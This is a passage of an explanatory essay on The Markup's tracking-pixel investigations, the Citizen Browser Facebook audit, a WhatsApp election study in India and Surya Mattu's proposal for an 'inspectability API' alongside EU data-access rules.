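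In June, Mattu, Waller, Todd Feathers and Simon Fondrie-Teitler tested the websites of Newsweek's top 100 American hospitals. On 33 of them, clicking a button to schedule an appointment sent data to Facebook, they reported in The Markup's *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* (2022). They also found the pixel inside the password-protected patient portals of seven hospital systems, where it sent details such as medical conditions and prescriptions.

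Angwin wrote in The Markup's *Facebook’s Pervasive Pixel* (2022) that without the volunteers "no one would have known" about the data sharing. This is most convincing for the patient portals, which outsiders can't log in to, but reporters can click the appointment buttons on a hospital's public website without volunteers. Meta told The Markup that it filters out potentially sensitive health data before storing it. Nobody could check that claim from a browser, which shows only the data that leaves the page.

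Mattu had left The Markup by August 2022, and the series continued without him. That November, The Markup's *Tax Filing Websites Have Been Sending Users’ Financial Information to Facebook* (2022) reported that H&R Block, TaxAct and TaxSlayer were sending Facebook their customers' names and email addresses, and often their income and refund amounts.

Many of the websites changed quickly. After the hospital story, 28 hospitals removed the pixel or blocked it from sending patient information, according to The Markup's *Pixel Hunt*. Novant Health, a hospital network in North Carolina, notified 1.3 million patients that it might have shared their data.

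After The Markup's reporting, a congressional report led by Senator Elizabeth Warren concluded in July 2023 that tax companies had recklessly shared taxpayers' data with Meta, and recommended that federal agencies investigate. That September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned the tax companies that sharing such data could cost them up to $50,000 per incident, Lecher reported.

The FTC has since gone beyond warnings in a similar case. *Hims & Hers Sued Over Sharing Health Data With Meta, Snap* (Levine, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FTC joined Utah and California in suing Hims & Hers, an online health company, for allegedly sharing customers' health information with Meta and Snap. The company denies the allegations. The suit concerns the same practice The Markup investigated, but The Markup's work may not have prompted it. Here too, the regulators targeted the company that allegedly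 sent the data.

### The lawsuits

Patients and taxpayers have had mixed results in court. A Houston hospital system defeated a federal wiretapping suit in 2025 because the court found it had used the pixel for marketing, without intending to violate HIPAA. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Hospital Cleared of Wiretap Liability Over Meta Pixel* (2025) reports that two advertising agencies had told the hospital the pixel was safe, while a journalist from The Markup had warned it about sensitive health information. If Mattu is right that much of the harm comes from carelessness, laws that require intent will often not apply to it.

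In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to let a few named users of tax-filing websites sue Meta in a class action, on behalf of everyone in their position. Trevino (2026), in *Court Denies Class Certification in Meta Pixel Case*, explains that the named plaintiffs had to prove that Meta had collected their own data from each site they were suing over. Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented Meta, said the evidence showed that Meta had received no tax-filing information about any of these plaintiffs.

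The Markup's findings could not fill this gap, because its reporters had shown that tax websites sent customers' financial data to Meta, not what a particular customer's browser sent. The judge also declined to order Meta to stop collecting the data, partly because there was no evidence that it had collected any from the named plaintiffs since 2023. If the tax sites stopped sending the data because of the reporting, the reporting made such an order harder to win.

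Patients had more success than the tax plaintiffs. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge in the same district allowed Facebook users to sue Meta as four classes over health data, according to *A class action lawsuit alleging the Meta pixel illegally collected patient data* (Richards, 2026). Narrower class definitions may have helped. The tax plaintiffs had tried to include anyone whose data from the tax sites appeared in Meta's database, whether or not it was financial. Three of the four health classes cover specific kinds of information, such as clicks on appointment buttons or messages that identify a patient's doctor or condition.

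The patients also allege that the pixel's default settings sent Meta protected health information for most of the period. The Pixel Hunt data makes this plausible, since most of the events in it were default ones. The ruling only allows the case to proceed as a class action. Meta has not lost or settled the case, and nobody has received any money.

### Did any of it matter to Meta?

Waller, who had worked on the hospital story, thought it had led to little at Meta beyond warning letters and a few class actions. Mattu told her that "even if the forest is burning, planting seeds still matters". She compared the work to picking up litter, which leaves the street clean for a moment even if more trash comes.

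Waller was right that most of the changes happened at the websites and not at Meta, though the health case could still change that. Mattu's answer is a sensible way for one engineer to keep going, but it is too forgiving as a standard for judging the work. The test behind persistent monitoring is whether the harm has stopped, and by that test the removals at 28 hospitals count for much more than seeds in a fire.

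The litter comparison fits a more recent case well. In September 2026 The Markup and Agência Pública, a Brazilian newsroom, reported that the medical booking site Doctoralia was sending appointment information to other companies. When someone in Bogotá booked a psychologist, for example, TikTok received details of the appointment, according to The Markup's *How TikTok and Google ended up with information about doctors’ appointments* (2026). Google and LinkedIn received similar data from users in several Latin American countries.

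Within a month, Doctoralia had removed the trackers or changed them so that they no longer collected personal information. Reporters confirmed this by checking the sites' traffic again for The Markup's *World’s largest health appointment platform dumps its web trackers after Markup investigation* (2026). Doctoralia's parent company said an internal review had found no privacy concerns, and that it was making the changes to give users "an extra layer of peace of mind".

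## What outside audits cannot see, and the access Mattu wants

Blacklight can inspect a website by visiting it anonymously. That doesn't work for Facebook, which shows each user a different feed and different group recommendations. To learn what Facebook promotes, and to whom, an auditor has to see the site through many people's accounts. In 2020, The Markup built Citizen Browser to do this, with Mattu as lead engineer. Reporters used it to catch Facebook breaking a promise, but they couldn't explain why it had happened until a former employee leaked the company's files.

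### How Citizen Browser worked

The main source Facebook offered journalists was CrowdTangle, a tool that counted reactions to public posts but not how often Facebook had shown those posts. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* reports that Facebook criticized journalists who used CrowdTangle to judge what the site was amplifying. Facebook said they would need to know how many people saw each post, but it did not publish those numbers.

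The Markup instead recruited a panel through a survey company, which paid the members. The panel had about 1,000 people when the project launched in January 2021. Waller writes in *Citizen Browser* that more than 3,500 people in the United States and 600 in Germany joined over the life of the project.

Angwin first imagined a browser extension. Mattu argued for a separate program because people rarely used Facebook on a desktop computer anymore, and an extension would have recorded only the pages they opened there. Members installed his team's desktop app and signed in to Facebook once, in a browser the app controlled. One to three times a day, the app opened the member's Facebook home page and the pages where Facebook suggests groups and other pages to follow. It saved and uploaded the code and a screenshot of each page.

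Other software then removed names, profile pictures, comments, friend requests and anything else that might identify members or their friends. It kept shared links, advertisements, public posts and suggested groups and pages. Nobody at The Markup saw the members' raw files, and the system deleted them after a month. The app did not record what members clicked or read, so a recommendation in the data is one that Facebook showed a member, who may not have noticed it.

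Mattu told Angwin that protecting the panel took "some really insane engineering" and probably doubled the work. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Forensics Tool* (2021) reports that building the tool took 10 months and eight engineers, plus about a dozen other people for design, support and privacy. Few newsrooms could afford a project of that size.

### The promise about political groups

Around the 2020 election, Facebook promised several times, once under oath to Congress, to stop recommending political groups. On January 19, 2021, Leon Yin and Alfred Ng reported in The Markup that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook had recommended most often to the panel in December were political. Facebook had recommended partisan groups most often to panelists who had voted for Donald Trump. The Markup's *Lawmaker Questions Facebook on Broken Election Related Promise* (2021) reports that Senator Ed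 Markey asked Facebook to explain the discrepancy a week later. The day after Markey's request, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told investors that the company would stop these recommendations permanently.

The Markup kept measuring, and its *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) reports that between February and June, only one of the top 100 groups was political, but just under a third of the panel's 2,315 members still received a recommendation for at least one political group. Facebook replied that the flagged groups were just 0.2 percent of all the groups it recommended to the panel, and that it had recommended more than three-quarters of the flagged groups to only one person each.

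These figures are compatible because Facebook counted groups and The Markup counted people. The panel received recommendations for more than 460,000 groups, and 0.2 percent of that is about 900. Hundreds of rarely recommended groups can together reach a lot of people. Counting people is the better test of a promise to stop, though the drop from 12 groups to one suggests that Facebook had fixed much of the problem.

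The panel data could not explain what had gone wrong. Facebook blamed "technical issues". The details came out in October 2021 from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had given to Congress. According to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), Facebook updated its list of political groups in real time, but its recommendation systems used stored copies that were sometimes a day or two old.

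Facebook had also chosen to classify groups by their last seven days of content. A group that went a week without posting anything Facebook's software labeled political came off the list, and Facebook could recommend it again. By the company's own count, this turnover accounted for almost 90 percent of the times Facebook showed users a recommendation for a political group.

A bigger panel probably would not have revealed a seven-day rule. But Facebook's staff began investigating on the day The Markup's story ran, so the outside audit made the company look for a cause that only its employees could find. That cause fits Mattu's view that carelessness does more harm than complexity, since Facebook's main mistake was choosing a bad time window.

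### Who was missing from the panel

About 95 percent of the people approached for the panel never joined. Some lacked the required computer, Chrome browser or active Facebook account. Others did not trust an outside app on their computer or had other privacy concerns. Trump voters made up 28 percent of the panel in December 2020, compared with 47 percent of the national vote, and Hispanic people made up 6 percent, compared with 16 percent of the population.

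The app also excluded people who only go online by phone. Mattu had found a way around people's reluctance to open Facebook on a computer, but participants still had to own a computer. The Markup cited Pew Research figures showing that a quarter of Hispanic households relied on smartphones for internet access in 2019, about twice the share of white households.

These gaps barely weaken the finding about political groups. Facebook had promised to stop recommending them, so the reporters only had to show that it still did. Since Trump voters received the most such recommendations, a panel with a representative share of them would probably have received more.

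The gaps matter far more in comparisons between groups of people, especially in small samples. For its first story, on the Georgia Senate runoffs, The Markup had 58 panel members in the state and received data from an average of 25 a day. The Markup's *Launching Citizen Browser* gives the Hispanic share of this panel as 1.7 percent, which is one person.

### What privacy cost in reproducibility

Barenstein found ProPublica's mistake in the COMPAS files three years after publication because he could download the files. Citizen Browser's original captures no longer existed after a month, so nobody could recheck them. The Markup published its list of political groups and its method on GitHub, so a critic could argue that a particular group was not political. But the critic could not confirm that the software had read the pages correctly.

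This was a real risk because Facebook often changed its design, and at different times for different users, so the team had to run several parsers (programs that pick out parts of a page) side by side. If a parser dropped something and nobody noticed within a month, the team could not recover it. The Markup hired a security firm, Trail of Bits, to review the app and its servers over four days in December 2020, but the firm checked the system's security, not the accuracy of its data.

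Later projects have faced the same choice. The National Internet Observatory, an academic panel, tells its participants that it will never release data about individuals, because it cannot remove every identifying detail, such as a participant's search for their own name. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) warns that outsiders could infer people's political leanings from donated data if researchers do not protect it.

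The Markup made the right choice, because a leak would have hurt the people who had trusted it with their accounts. But its readers had to take more on trust than ProPublica's did.

### Facebook's code change

In early September 2021, Citizen Browser began collecting less data. The Markup's developers found that Facebook had added junk text to its ARIA tags, hidden labels that screen readers use to read a page aloud to blind people. Researchers used the same labels to navigate Facebook's pages. New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected political advertisements from volunteers, also lost much of its data until its team found a fix. The Markup's redaction software relied partly on these tags to find personal details to remove, so changing them could threaten the panel's privacy as well as the supply of data.

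A Facebook spokesperson said in The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data*, "We did not make any code changes to block these research projects." Facebook's earlier actions gave reason for suspicion. A month before, it had disabled the accounts of the Ad Observatory's researchers, alleging that they had broken its terms of service, and in 2019 it had changed its code in a way that blocked ad collection by ProPublica, Mozilla and a British group. But the junk text also made ad blockers less effective, which would have been a sufficient commercial motive.

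Facebook's intent is unclear from the evidence. For anyone planning an outside audit, the motive matters less than the fact that the auditor's tool depends on the company's pages and can break whenever the company rewrites them.

### WhatsApp Watch

At Princeton, Mattu turned to WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. WhatsApp encrypts messages and has no public feed to capture, so the data has to come from somebody in the chat. In *Princeton's Digital Witness Lab Will Investigate How WhatsApp Misinformation Affects Elections Abroad*, he told Compton that some of the worst harms occur where there is less regulation and scrutiny than in the West. In 2025, Krakow listed India, Sri Lanka and South Africa among the countries the lab had studied.

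The lab and the news site Rest of World studied how India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) used WhatsApp before the 2024 election. Srishti Jaswal, a journalist in the Himalayan town of Mandi, joined locally promoted groups and shared messages from 20 of them with the lab. Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024) divides these into 10 openly political groups, five "surrogate" groups that party workers helped run without a political label, and five "organic" community groups.

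That January, Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated a Hindu temple in Ayodhya on the site of a mosque destroyed in 1992. The lab compared the three days around the ceremony with the week before. Average daily messages rose from 124 to 234 in the political groups and from 129 to 255 in the surrogate groups, but only from 62 to 72 in the organic ones. Researchers also read and labeled 713 messages that people had forwarded at least twice. Of those about the temple, 14 percent expressed anti-Muslim sentiment, compared with 5 percent of the others.

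The lab was measuring what party workers did with WhatsApp, not the output of an automated system, so this was not strictly an algorithmic audit. It also depended on interviews, because a surrogate group can look like any other local chat. As with Facebook's seven-day rule, the explanation came from insiders, in this case party workers who told reporters what the groups were for.

The lab used a small convenience sample. BJP workers ran a network of more than 400 groups in Mandi alone, according to a Rest of World story republished by the Pulitzer Center, and Jaswal found no comparable groups for other parties. The lab also couldn't check every doubtful claim, so it dropped its "disinformation" label from the main analysis. This was a significant loss because Mattu had started WhatsApp Watch to document misinformation.

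Consent was harder to obtain than it had been for Citizen Browser. Chauchard and Garimella (2023) list five possible problems with donated WhatsApp data, the first being the consent of a chat's other participants. The lab used only groups that had at least six members and existed to broadcast messages or discuss public events, and it removed phone numbers and display names. The smallest group in the study had 32 members, though the minimum of six seems low for calling a chat public.

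### The inspectability API

In his November 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Mattu asked for a law that would make much of this improvisation unnecessary. He proposed an "inspectability API". An API lets one program request data or functions from another, as when a phone app uses the camera. Mattu's version would let people take their data out of the apps and websites they use and pass it to reporters, academics or local campaigners.

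The statement doesn't list what an export would contain. For Facebook, a sensible minimum would be what Citizen Browser collected: the posts, ads and recommendations the company had shown the user. If the export also covered phone apps, audits could include the people Citizen Browser had to exclude, and site redesigns would no longer break the auditors' software. People unwilling to share their data with strangers would still decline to take part.

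Mattu compares this interface with accessibility APIs, which let developers make their apps legible to screen readers. He argues that companies already have to provide accessibility features, and that the law could require inspectability in much the same way. The comparison is apt because Citizen Browser had been using Facebook's accessibility tags as a makeshift inspectability API. But it also exposes a weakness in the proposal, because in 2021 the tags were still there but full of junk. An accessibility expert who reviewed the code for The Markup said that it broke many basic rules of accessible design. A law would therefore have to set a quality standard for exports and make someone responsible for testing them.

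Mattu was more tentative about artificial intelligence and said the details needed further research. At a minimum, he wanted each company to tell users, in a standard, machine-readable form, when AI was making decisions about them and which of their data the company was using to train AI products. A notice that software had screened a job application would not reveal whether the software was biased, but rejected applicants would know there was something to investigate. If enough of them shared their notices and results, an auditor could compare them.

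He also wanted services such as ChatGPT to disclose the sources of their training data, so that writers and artists could learn whether a company was making money from their work without consent. This disclosure would have to be public and separate from account exports, because a novelist who has never used ChatGPT has no account data to export.

Mattu believes that rules for particular AI harms will always lag, because nobody can predict many of those harms. He told the senators that technology companies do not often set out to hurt their users but may not think much about the consequences of their products. He said that having to disclose what they do would force them to think ahead. The seven-day rule gives this some support, because once it became public, misinformation researchers told The Markup that it was always likely to fall short. But a personal export would not have included the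 rule, because it was about groups and was not part of any user's data.

Privacy is the most obvious difficulty. A person's Facebook data is full of other people's posts, names and comments, and those people have not agreed to share anything. Citizen Browser's engineers spent months building software to remove these details. With a standard export, either the company would have to remove the details first, and could remove too much, or every newsroom and advocacy group that received the data would need similar software.

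Exports could also attract thieves, who would only have to persuade people to share their files. Facebook could point out that it restricted its own API after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data through a quiz app. In his statement, Mattu does not say who would check the recipients.

The company would also produce the data, so auditors would have to trust its account of what it served. Citizen Browser recorded the pages Facebook served instead of relying on an export. Facebook once gave incomplete data to researchers in Social Science One, an academic partnership, and the error was discovered only when a professor noticed that the numbers did not match another Facebook report. Auditors would still need some independent captures to check exports against, so the API could not entirely replace tools like Citizen Browser.

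Exports also would not usually reveal causes. Outsiders can sometimes detect a change in an algorithm from a long enough record. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analyzed interactions with 5.2 million public posts by 40 American news organizations, going back to 2016. But interactions are an indirect measure of how often Facebook showed the posts, and the data came from an analytics company with access to Facebook's API, so even this audit depended on Facebook's permission.

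Data from inside the company may not be enough either. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) used a dataset from Facebook, but could not separate the influence of the company's recommendations from that of users' friends and the pages users followed.

### Access under European law

The European Union already requires some access, though in a different way. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms and search engines give data to researchers, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

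*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes to data. Researchers apply directly to the company for data that is already public. For anything else, a national regulator has to vet them and submit the request on their behalf. The second route opened on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025).

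Nearly a year later, regulators had not yet approved a single request for non-public data, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports her talk of September 16, 2026. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests, study a "systemic risk" and apply separately for each platform, so a newsroom like The Markup could not apply for itself. Mattu's API would let people give their data directly to a reporter, without asking a regulator.

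The European route could give researchers more of a company's internal data, if it starts to work. Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own experiments, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. These results are much better evidence of causes than any number of personal data exports. The law also now covers at least one major AI product, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a search engine in August 2026.

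Access that depends on a company's goodwill has become scarcer. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that X, formerly Twitter, ended free API access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. The Commission has had some success in reversing this at X. *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (Executive Digest, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' access to data, and gave the company until mid-January 2027, six months, to carry it out.
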